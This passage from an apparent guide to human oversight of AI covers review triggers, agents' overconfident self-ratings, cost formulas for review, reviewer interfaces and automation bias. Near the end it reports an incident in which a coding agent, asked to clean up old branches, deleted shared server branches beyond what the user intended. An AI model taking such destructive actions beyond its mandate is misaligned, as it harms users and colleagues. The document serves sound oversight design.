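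Value and permission triggers are the most dependable because ordinary software can compare an amount with a limit or an action with a list. They still need careful wording, since a limit of $500 per refund won't catch ten refunds of $60 to the same customer. The shop should also limit the total per customer. Subject triggers are harder to build because a simple keyword filter for "allergy" would miss a customer who writes "my face has been burning since Tuesday".

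Random samples are easy to drop when reviewers are busy, but the other triggers find only the problems the team expected. Without a sample of the cases that no other trigger flagged, the shop can't estimate how many errors get through.

### Why stated confidence is a weak trigger

The simplest way to trigger review based on uncertainty is to have the model rate its confidence in each output and send low-confidence outputs to a person. To be useful, these ratings should be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers rated at 90% confidence are right. Faulty outputs should also tend to get lower ratings than sound ones.

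*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties on 100 difficult programming tasks. One agent wrote a code change, and a second agent built on the same model examined it and estimated the probability that it was correct. In the last column, 0.5 means that the estimates ranked correct changes above incorrect ones no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct change got a higher estimate than every incorrect one.

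| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The poor ranking is the more serious problem for a trigger. A team can correct overconfidence by rescaling the numbers against past results, and Kaddour and colleagues removed almost all of the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex this way. But rescaling leaves the cases in the same order, so the faulty changes remain mixed in with the sound ones.

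Telling the second agent to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed changes that still received a confidence of at least 70% fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. A trigger for human review that misses nearly half of the failures is still weak. The tasks were hard and newer models now exist, so the gaps could be smaller for an assistant that answers simple questions.

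*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports confidence scores consistently higher than the success rate, but describes them as useful for ranking. The two results suggest that ranking quality varies with the task and method, so a team should test it on its own cases before relying on it.

Two studies help explain the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared models' confidence in their own answers with their confidence in identical answers supplied by a user. Across six models with public weights, confidence was up to 26% higher for the models' own answers. Presenting the answer as the user's when asking for a confidence score reduced the bias, and a team can easily try this. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools that gather evidence,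 such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. This is a problem for a support assistant, which may express more confidence in a reply based on an outdated help page than in one based on no page.

Long tasks add a mathematical difficulty. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, is right 95% of the time at each step, states exactly that confidence, and succeeds only if every step is right. If the errors are independent, it completes

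0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of its tasks. If all the errors fall in the same few tasks, it completes 95%, and if no task contains more than one error, it completes only 50%. The confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, yet it doesn't show which of them applies. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, make this point formally and found in real agent runs that errors at different steps are related. In their experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of the step.

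A team might instead let the model decide when to ask for help. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and told them how accurate a prediction would be. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases. That accuracy was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, two models from the same company. A team that swaps one for the other could therefore get a very different number of reviews, even with the same rules.

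Giving the models the costs helped unevenly. When the researchers told the small model Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer cost four times as much as asking a person, its share of right choices rose from 62% to 64%. Adding extended reasoning raised the share to 79%. Training on worked examples of the calculation raised it to almost 100%, but it fell to about 84% when the prompt left out the accuracy figure, because the model's output relied on a made-up figure instead. Ordinary software can easily compare two costs, so the team should leave that step to software and concentrate on estimating the error rate.

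There is also evidence that better signals are possible. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to state their confidence at each step and rewarded them according to whether the task succeeded. This made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate predictor on signals including the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it reports missing evidence or an unclear policy. The predictor gave better trade-offs between accuracy and cost than the existing methods it was compared with. Reporting the reason for doubt also helps, because a senior reviewer can deal with an ambiguous image, but someone has to rewrite an unclear policy.

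Both methods need many cases with known outcomes, which a new product doesn't have. Until a team has tested its own confidence signal, it can use low confidence as an extra reason for review, but high confidence should never exempt a case that another trigger has flagged.

### When a review prevents more harm than it costs

Four quantities determine whether reviewing a type of case pays:

- p, the probability that the output or action is wrong
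- d, the catch rate, or share of errors that the reviewer stops
- h, the harm that one uncaught error causes
- c, the cost of one review

Without a review, the expected harm per case is p × h. With a review, the company pays c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost p × (1 − d) × h on average. Review is therefore the cheaper option if

c + p × (1 − d) × h < p × h

Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves

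**p × d × h > c**

The break-even harm, above which review pays, is c / (p × d).

Suppose the support assistant is wrong in 2% of cases, reviewers catch 60% of its errors, and a review takes three minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, which makes $1.50. The break-even harm is then

$1.50 / (0.02 × 0.60) = $125

A routine reply with $40 at stake is below this figure. Reviewing it would cost $1.50 and prevent an average of 0.02 × 0.60 × $40 = $0.48 of harm, so the shop should review only a sample of such replies. Reviewing a $600 refund prevents an average of $7.20 of harm, so the shop should review every such refund. Over 1,000 of these refunds, the reviews cost $1,500 and stop 12 of the 20 faulty payments, which saves $7,200. The other eight still go out and cost $4,800.

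The result depends heavily on the catch rate, which the shop has to measure. If reviewers are overloaded and catch only 20% of errors, the break-even harm rises to

$1.50 / (0.02 × 0.20) = $375

Reviewing $600 refunds is still worthwhile, but reviewing $250 refunds no longer is. The $375 threshold shouldn't be permanent, because if the shop stops reviewing smaller refunds, reviewers will have more time for each remaining case and may catch more errors, which would lower the break-even harm again.

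*Queue & AI* (2026) models this connection between workload and review. Each minute spent on one output delays everything behind it, so a long queue makes reviewer time more expensive than wages alone. In the model, the more expensive this delay is, the higher the risk of error must be for a review to be worthwhile. That threshold is lower when errors are more expensive or review is more effective. A team with a fixed number of reviewers can apply a related result from *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026). If there is time for 100 reviews a day, the best choice is to review the 100 cases with the largest expected saving, or fewer if the saving falls to zero before the hundredth.

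DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume a reviewer who makes no mistakes and reach a similar rule, that a system should act alone only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − c / h, which is 99.75% for the $600 refund and 96.25% for the $40 reply. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for errors that remain after review and also concludes that no single confidence threshold is generally best for items with different consequences. For example, if the shop sent everything below 95% confidence to a person, an assistant that is right 98% of the time and reports 98% confidence would pay every $600 refund without review.

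The simple rule treats each case separately, but an agent's errors can spread. If the assistant saves a wrong address, later parcels go there too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this effect in a formula for the average cost per action:

T(a) = c × (1 − a) + H × a × (1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, H is the expected harm of one unreviewed action before errors spread, and β measures how strongly they spread. If β is zero, the best choice under the formula is to review everything when H is greater than c and nothing when it is less. If errors do spread, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when H is below c. In the paper's example, about a fifth of an agent's actions should be reviewed when H is a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when H is 80% of it. These shares depend on assumed values, and they would change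 if reviewers missed errors, because the formula counts no harm from reviewed actions.

### What human review costs

Reviewers' wages can exceed the price of the model. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts human oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable costs of running a bank's customer-service agent, a figure that MongoDB's Wei You Pan cited. Oversight is a smaller share of the total cost, which also includes fixed costs such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey attributes the figure to its own analysis and work with clients, but gives no sample or method that others could check.

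When an agent handles bank account openings, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of its runs. It advises companies to redesign their workflows to reduce exceptions and simplify reviews. The break-even rule supports this advice. If the shop halves the review time by displaying the order, the payment and the refund policy beside each request, c falls to $0.75 and the break-even harm falls to $62.50. The same budget then covers twice as many reviews.

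*The Checking Problem* points out that a tool saves effort even when a person reviews all of its output, provided that checking the output takes much less effort than producing it, as when the tool copies fields from a form. In work that depends on judgement, the reviewer may have to repeat most of the reasoning to check a decision, in which case the tool saves almost no effort.

### Where the calculation should not decide

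The break-even rule compares average costs to the company. That is reasonable for most refunds, but several things are missing from it.

A customer who loses access to an account because of their name or nationality has been wronged, even if the shop's financial records don't show it. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of a moderation error from the business a company would lose when customers left. This method is practical, but it ignores the harm to someone who saw a violent video or whose lawful post disappeared. If an error can violate someone's rights, the company should first decide whether to require human review, then consider the costs.

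Averages are a sound basis for deciding what to check when losses are small and frequent, but not when harm is irreversible. If a deletion destroys the only copy of a customer's records, the savings from skipping a thousand other reviews do not restore them. For the same reason, a qualified person should write or approve the allergen answers, even if errors are very rare.

If a law or contract requires a person to review a decision, the company must provide the review even when c exceeds the expected saving.

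Waiting for a person's approval can itself do harm. If a thief has probably taken over an account, the assistant should freeze payments at once, and an employee should review the freeze within minutes. A short freeze is easy to undo, but the money may be gone if the assistant waits for approval.

**Wrongful rejections.** Reviewers also stop outputs that were correct. If f is the false alarm rate and w is the cost of one wrongful rejection, the rule becomes

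p × d × h > c + (1 − p) × f × w

The support assistant's break-even harm rises from $125 to about $174 if the false alarm rate is 3% and each customer who wrongly has to wait or complain costs $20. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that handing a group of cases to a reviewer improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. Accuracy can therefore fall if a tired employee who is right 95% of the time redoes every decision made by an assistant that is right 98% of the time.

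The shop should first set aside the cases where law, rights or irreversible harm rule out using the break-even rule, and choose either mandatory review or no automation for each. It can then apply the rule to the rest.

### No general thresholds

The sources that agree on matching review to risk also list similar factors. Pan's article in The Business Times lists customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty, which largely match IMDA's factors and the questions Dayos asked. None of these sources gives a threshold for money, error rate or confidence at which every company should require review. IMDA mentions approval for payments above "a predefined amount" but leaves the amount to the organisation.

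The formulas only turn a company's own figures into a threshold, so they do not fill this gap. A second shop with the same reviewers, but an assistant that is wrong in 1% of cases instead of 2%, would break even at $250. If it copied the first shop's limit of $125, it would pay for reviews that cost more than they save.

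## Helping reviewers find errors in generated text and code

The usefulness of human review depends on what share of errors reviewers catch, and errors in generated drafts are hard to catch. Wrong sentences read as smoothly as correct ones, most drafts contain no serious error, and nothing in the draft shows where an error might be. Checking everything may also take as long as writing the text. Suppose an insurance employee reviews letters that a language model drafts from claim files. One letter promises up to €5,000 for water damage, but the policy allows only €3,000. The employee will notice the error only by opening the policy, and has no particular reason to do so for this letter.

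Some interface changes help, mainly those that bring the evidence closer to the draft or make the reviewer think before accepting it. Most are supported by only one or two experiments, and several by none. The reviewer's knowledge of the subject, time and freedom to reject the draft probably matter at least as much as the interface.

### How wrong output affects the people who check it

Medicine has some of the clearest measurements. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original suggestions, and half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning at 84.9% with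 the original suggestions and 73.3% with the partly faulty ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong suggestions may have been larger.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing correct help rather than from following bad advice.

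An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced a larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The AI product was simulated and the experiment used no language model, so the figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

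Other evidence suggests that professionals don't simply copy what a chatbot writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. However, the comparison did not measure whether doctors noticed the chatbot's mistakes.

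Researchers call it overreliance when people accept wrong output and underreliance when they reject sound output. Both matter in judging an interface, because a measure that makes employees distrust every letter will reduce overreliance but also make them waste time rewriting good letters.

### Links to sources

A product can link each factual statement to its source document so that the reviewer can compare the two. For the claims letter, a useful link opens the policy at the clause on water damage, because a link to the whole 60-page policy leaves most of the search to the employee.

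Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 participants answer difficult factual questions using prepared responses from an invented model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation (supporting details for the answer), and whether it came with clickable sources. Sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. Explanations increased reliance on both.

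The result for explanations is consistent with a smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues and with much of the older research on AI advice. A paragraph of reasons under the claims letter would probably make the employee more willing to send it, whether or not the amount is right.

Participants relied less, however, on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, as three of the twelve did. Si and colleagues had found the same. A product could use this by generating important figures several times and showing any disagreement, though three examples are a small basis for a design rule.

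Links have two main weaknesses:

- **The source may not support the statement.** Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that found frequent inaccurate sources and unsupported statements.
- **The reviewer may not open it.** In another study they cite, participants rarely clicked on the links. Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

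Displaying the relevant passage beside the sentence should reduce the second problem because reviewers would not have to click to see it. The experiment with Theta did not test this version.

### Marked uncertainty

Another approach is to colour the words or passages most likely to be wrong. This saves time if the reviewer reads only the coloured parts closely, so it works only if the colour falls on the errors.

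The easiest signal to obtain is the probability that a language model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. But a low probability often means only that several wordings were possible, such as "about" and "approximately". The model may also assign a high probability to an incorrect amount, such as €5,000 in place of the correct figure.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested this signal with 30 programmers who used AI code suggestions. Highlighting the tokens with the lowest probability was no more helpful than no highlighting. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted edits when the highlights instead marked tokens that a separate model predicted they would likely edit. The AI models are old by now, but the distinction is still useful because reviewers need to know which words probably need changing, and an unusual word may be correct.

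A larger experiment, reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), was also discouraging. The researchers asked 400 people to solve logic puzzles from the US law school admission test and estimate the contents of jars in photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The other groups saw it with a disclaimer, with uncertain tokens highlighted, or as hints without the final answer.

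Of the three measures, highlighting changed reliance the least, and it worsened participants' opinion of the advice. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, and only on the logic puzzles. In general, the measures reduced overreliance but also reduced useful reliance. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, so the results are weak evidence of how lawyers would review contracts.

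A signal from outside the drafting model may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians to diagnose six cases using ChatGPT-5.1's suggestions, with or without two cues beside them. Half of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. The first cue was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The second was a rating for the particular case, shown with a traffic light, which was the average of ratings from three models from different families.

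Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or substantial. Both cues appeared together, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The trial is reported in a preprint, and the physicians had all received AI training.

A traffic light requires three extra model calls per case. It can also make reviewers less careful: if all three models make the same mistake, a wrong suggestion gets a green light, and the reviewer has less reason to look closely than without the light. A team that adopts this design should test it on errors that the other models miss.

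### Showing each change

When an AI system revises an existing text, the product can show every insertion and deletion and let the reviewer accept or reject each one. Programmers call this comparison a diff. Suppose the insurance employee asks for a simpler version of an 800-word standard letter, and the system drops the sentence about the appeal deadline. The omission is very hard to notice in the new version alone, but a diff shows the deleted sentence crossed out.

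For related pieces of work, Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend that the system complete a logical unit and then present the whole batch as a diff. They report no experiment testing this. The case for diffs rests on their long use in programming and on the plausible idea that people check a short list of changes more carefully than a long text.

A diff also omits unchanged files, so a developer may approve a harmless-looking change to one function without seeing that another file depends on the old behaviour. A completely new draft has no earlier version to compare with.

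For new drafts, software can compare the text with the data behind it. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, built such a system for plain-language medication instructions. It checks the generated text against structured medication data and sends it to a human reviewer if the dosage, timing or route of administration differs, or if a safety warning is missing. In the claims letter, the same method would place the policy's €3,000 beside the draft's €5,000. The paper reports no user study, so it shows that the design is feasible but not how many errors reviewers catch with it. The method also works only for facts that exist in structured form.

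### Asking for the reviewer's own answer first

A product can counter anchoring, the pull of an answer seen first, by keeping the draft hidden until the reviewer has recorded a view.

The best-known experiment predates today's generative products. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to make decisions about replacing ingredients in meals. They tested three designs meant to keep people from quickly accepting the AI's recommendation: participants had to decide before seeing it, wait for it, or request it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing a recommendation and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

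A later study of veterinary radiologists suggests a more modest benefit. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) found that participants who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. They were no better at recognising which advice to follow. Asking reviewers to judge first is therefore most suitable where accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a sound one.

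All participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment also answered first, because the researchers feared that people with no stake in a question would otherwise follow the advice too readily. The study therefore can't show whether answering first helps, since no participants skipped that step.

If reviewers wrote a full answer before reading a long draft, they would lose the time the draft was meant to save. The insurance employee can instead record from the file whether to pay and how much, and then open the draft. That takes a minute or two and covers the facts that matter most to the customer. Before reading generated code, a developer can list the inputs that the function must handle. Mitchell and colleagues add that such notes leave a record for later analysis. These shortened versions are reasonable adaptations, but the two experiments involved short decisions, not whole drafts.

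### Deliberate delay and questions

The simplest form of delay keeps the "accept" button inactive for several seconds. The main result of the 2021 experiment pooled a waiting design with two others, so it is weak evidence for delay alone. A reviewer can easily spend the time looking at another window. At 20 seconds per letter, an employee who reviews 200 letters a day also loses about 67 minutes to waiting.

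Withholding part of the answer is another way to slow people down. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, participants given such hints relied more successfully on their own reasoning in both tasks but took significantly longer.

Asking reviewers a question at least gives them something to do during the pause. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-generated plans and the drafts based on them, for tasks such as analysing product reviews and restructuring meeting minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group identified the assumptions behind the plan's steps, another considered what would happen if an important step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

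The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty outputs, but the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group. It was not significant against the control group, the comparison a product team cares about most.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict even this. People who examined assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45). But the four groups rank in exactly the reverse of their order in the raw results, and the effect of the planted errors is also reversed. If the analysis swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, that would explain both reversals and mean that the questions helped. The paper describes the two orders as consistent and does not resolve the conflict, so the benefit of such questions remains uncertain.

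Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to which design worked. They rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not significantly outperform the control group and was more mentally demanding than examining assumptions alone. A team that chooses a design by asking users which they prefer could easily pick the wrong one.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" only at high-stakes moments. This seems sensible, because reviewers who see the same question on every letter will soon type the same answer every time.

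### Time and training

The physicians in the 2025 trial had 75 minutes for six cases, and faulty suggestions still lowered their scores. Reviewers need enough time, but having it does not guarantee that they will use it to look for errors.

According to BCG, a reviewer who receives a draft without supporting evidence tends either to research the answer, which cancels the time saved, or to accept it because it seems generally correct. A company can work out in advance which of these its targets encourage. If comparing a claims letter with the policy takes four minutes, an employee with seven hours for reviews can check 105 letters. To meet a target of 200, the employee would have to skip or shorten many of the checks, whatever the written procedure requires.

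Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts for long or high-stakes work, and rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted tasks. These proposals are worth trying because they are based on research into fatigue and attention, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't test them on people who review generated drafts.

The evidence so far for general AI training is disappointing. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically, yet they remained vulnerable to errors in that output. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course helped somewhat or not at all.

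Subject knowledge appears more protective. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern in a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, where a higher training level was associated with about 91% lower odds of the AI-related bias (odds ratio 0.09). The sample of residents was small, and the researchers want larger studies to confirm the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also describes higher rates of false agreement among non-specialists and junior trainees.

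These studies support choosing reviewers who could have written the draft themselves, although all are medical and none directly compares an AI course with experience in the subject. Even very experienced radiologists made errors more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, so expert reviewers still need easy access to the evidence.

### Authority to reject a draft

A reviewer may find the error and still let it pass. The insurance employee might need a supervisor's signature to reject a letter but only one click to send it. If the company also counts letters sent per hour, every rejection lowers the employee's figures.

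Mitchell and colleagues propose rewarding good oversight and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They also want reviewers to be independent of anyone who benefits when the output is approved. For example, a developer who has promised a feature by Friday should not be the only person to review its generated code. BCG suggests adding a "report" button to the interface, which takes little work to build. Neither source measures how much such changes increase the share of errors that reviewers catch.

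In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares reviewers who have responsibility without control to the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. When a largely automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the pilots had to take over suddenly after the autopilot disconnected.

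Elish's work analyses cases and does not estimate how often this happens, but it gives a team a useful question to ask about its own process. If the insurer sends out the wrong amount, will the investigation examine the hourly target of 200 letters and the missing link to the policy, or only the employee who pressed "send"? Employees who expect the investigation to examine only them have good reason to reject letters, but the target is a reason to approve them. The company should resolve this conflict before it assigns anyone to review.

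### Loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem in industrial plants and aircraft that applies to reviewers too. Designers automate what a machine can do and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But operators who rarely do the work get out of practice and know less about the current situation, yet they have to step in when conditions are unusual and the task needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

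*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres in Poland that had introduced AI software to point out possible growths. It compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without the software before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

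The drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study's design does not rule out other explanations. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed. The study covers 19 doctors and a few months on either side of the change. The software marks images and does not write text, so an editor's or programmer's skills may decline faster, more slowly or not at all.

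For generative products, Mitchell and colleagues cite early studies that link extended use to weaker critical thinking, including one that measured lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite research in which experienced developers became distant from the code they had to review and struggled to fix even simple problems. The research on developers is more relevant here, because brain connectivity during essay writing is only distantly related to the ability to catch a wrong policy limit.

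They discuss the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. This is convincing for agents, but a draft is more like a search result. People who review drafts may well learn where to be careful, as long as somebody tells them when they have missed an error.

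The proposed remedy is regular practice without AI. The insurer could have each reviewer write a few letters a week from the file alone. This takes up some of the time the product saves, and the amount of practice needed is unknown. Practice matters most for new employees, who may otherwise never learn to write the letters they are supposed to check.

### Does a proper check cancel the saving?

Writing about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) raise the more fundamental objection that human review is "conceptually incoherent" for many of the tasks organisations want general-purpose AI to perform.

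Their argument starts with older, narrow systems such as face-matching tools, which produce a score with a known error rate. An officer reviewing a match adds separate knowledge, such as where the suspect was that day, instead of repeating the matching. A language model that summarises a case file, however, produces the analysis the officer would otherwise have written. To find an error in it, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the summary adds nothing, or work it out from the file, which means doing the work again. The organisation therefore can't have both the full time saving and a meaningful review.

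The argument is correct for a complete check of some tasks, but not where checking takes much less effort than producing, the condition that *The Checking Problem* also sets. A reviewer saves time if

v + q × r < w

where w is the time to do the task unaided, v the time to check a draft, q the share of drafts that need repair, and r the time for a repair. With invented but realistic figures, the two kinds of task come out very differently:

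| Task | Unaided (w) | Check (v) | Repairs (q × r) | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims letter with three figures from the file | 25 minutes | 6 minutes | 10% × 10 = 1 minute | 18 minutes, or 72% |
| Summary of a 150-page case file | 190 minutes, including 150 of reading | 165 minutes, because the officer must read the file | 30% × 20 = 6 minutes | 19 minutes, or 10% |

The employee can check the letter quickly because they know which three figures matter and where to find them. Checking the summary takes longer because its worst error may be an omission. An officer can confirm every sentence against the file and still not learn that the summary leaves out a witness. To check it properly, the officer still has to do almost all of the reading, although the generated summary saves most of the writing.

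A trial with law students shows that AI can save a lot of time on some legal tasks without adding invented statements. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues had 127 students complete six legal tasks with different AI tools or without AI. A tool that retrieves legal sources raised productivity by roughly 38% to 115% on the tasks with significant gains, and the students' work contained about as many invented statements as work done without AI. A reasoning model that did not retrieve sources also raised productivity but led to more invented statements. The trial did not measure whether the students or the retrieval tool prevented the errors, and invented statements are only one kind of legal mistake.

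Automated tests can also check software in seconds. Relins and Birks cite research by Rein in which generated code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers assume code is correct once it passes. Tests mean that one part of the review takes little effort, but somebody still has to judge whether the code does what the customer needs and whether others can maintain it.

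The objection also leaves out partial checks. A review that catches 60% of errors can still prevent enough harm to justify the effort under the break-even rule for deciding what to check. However, it would be dishonest to present such a review as a guarantee.

Reviewers need the most help where checking is hardest, because people also check least there. The medical education review describes a positive correlation between the difficulty of verification and automation bias, meaning that users defer more readily to outputs that are harder to confirm. For the case file, a team could make checking easier by having the model list every witness, with the page on which each appears, and leave the assessment to the officer. The officer can check each entry against its page, but would still have to search the file to find a missing witness. If the product cannot provide a checkable output and an error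 would be serious, the team should assume that reviewing the output will take about as long as doing the work, and decide whether the product is still worth having.

Relins and Birks point out that it is hard to judge in advance how serious an error will be. A supervisor may use what looks like a routine incident summary to decide whether a child needs protection. The team therefore has to ask who will rely on the draft after its first reader.

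### Which measures have replicated support

The table lists a measure as replicated if independent studies found effects in the same direction. The judgements are about reviewing drafts, but most of the experiments used short questions or medical cases.

| Measure | Main evidence | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid explanations that only argue for the output | Kim and colleagues; Si and colleagues; older research on AI advice | Replicated: such explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers |
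| Make the reviewer think before accepting | Buçinca and colleagues; Fogliato and colleagues; Bo and colleagues | Replicated for lower reliance on AI, but people may also reject more sound output |
| Choose reviewers who know the subject | Mammography and breast-imaging studies | Similar results in several studies, all medical |
| Link statements to sources | Kim and colleagues | One large experiment |
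| Show contradictions | Kim and colleagues; Si and colleagues | Two studies, with few examples in the larger one |
| Rate each case with other models | Qazi and colleagues | One trial, combined with a second cue |
| Highlight low-probability words | *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*; Bo and colleagues | Little or no benefit in two studies |
| Ask about a plan's assumptions | Ghosh and colleagues | Unclear, because the two analyses conflict |
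| Show each change; compare drafts with stored data | Design reasoning and use in programming | Plausible |
| Breaks, rotation, separate roles, practice without AI | Research on fatigue and automation; the colonoscopy study for the risk of skill loss | Plausible for generated drafts |

A plausible measure can still be the right first step if it is cheap and easy to reverse. For the claims letters, the insurer could first display the policy's figures beside the draft, which costs little and shortens every check. It could then have employees record the amount before they see the letter, but only for large claims, where the extra minute is easiest to justify.

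## Approval, interruption and undo for AI agents

People who have to approve every action of an AI agent soon approve almost all of them, including dangerous ones. Makers of coding agents have responded by letting software check most actions and interrupting the user less often. A team designing an agent should first limit what the agent can reach and agree on the plan with the user, then ask for individual confirmation only for the few irreversible actions. Most of the figures behind this advice come from Anthropic and concern its own coding agent, Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence for agents that answer customers or move money.

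### One task, step by step

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a software project. Some exist only on a developer's computer, and others are on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the local ones.

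Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would have approved. No attacker was involved, and each step looked like reasonable problem-solving. The table shows where a person could have acted.

| Point in the task | What a person can do | In the branch case |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | State the goal and its limits | Ask for local branches only |
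| Plan | Correct the approach before work starts | Notice that the plan includes the server |
| Tool request | See which tool the agent wants to use, and on what | Read the delete command |
| Permission check | Approve or refuse, or leave the decision to a rule or a second model | Refuse the deletion |
| Execution | Interrupt | Stop the command partway, if there is time |
| Result | Inspect and undo | Restore the branches from a copy |
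| Log | Find out later what happened | Forbid such deletions in future |

Acting early usually takes less effort. Adding the word "local" to the instruction takes a second, while restoring the branches might take an afternoon and require apologies.

### Instructions and plans

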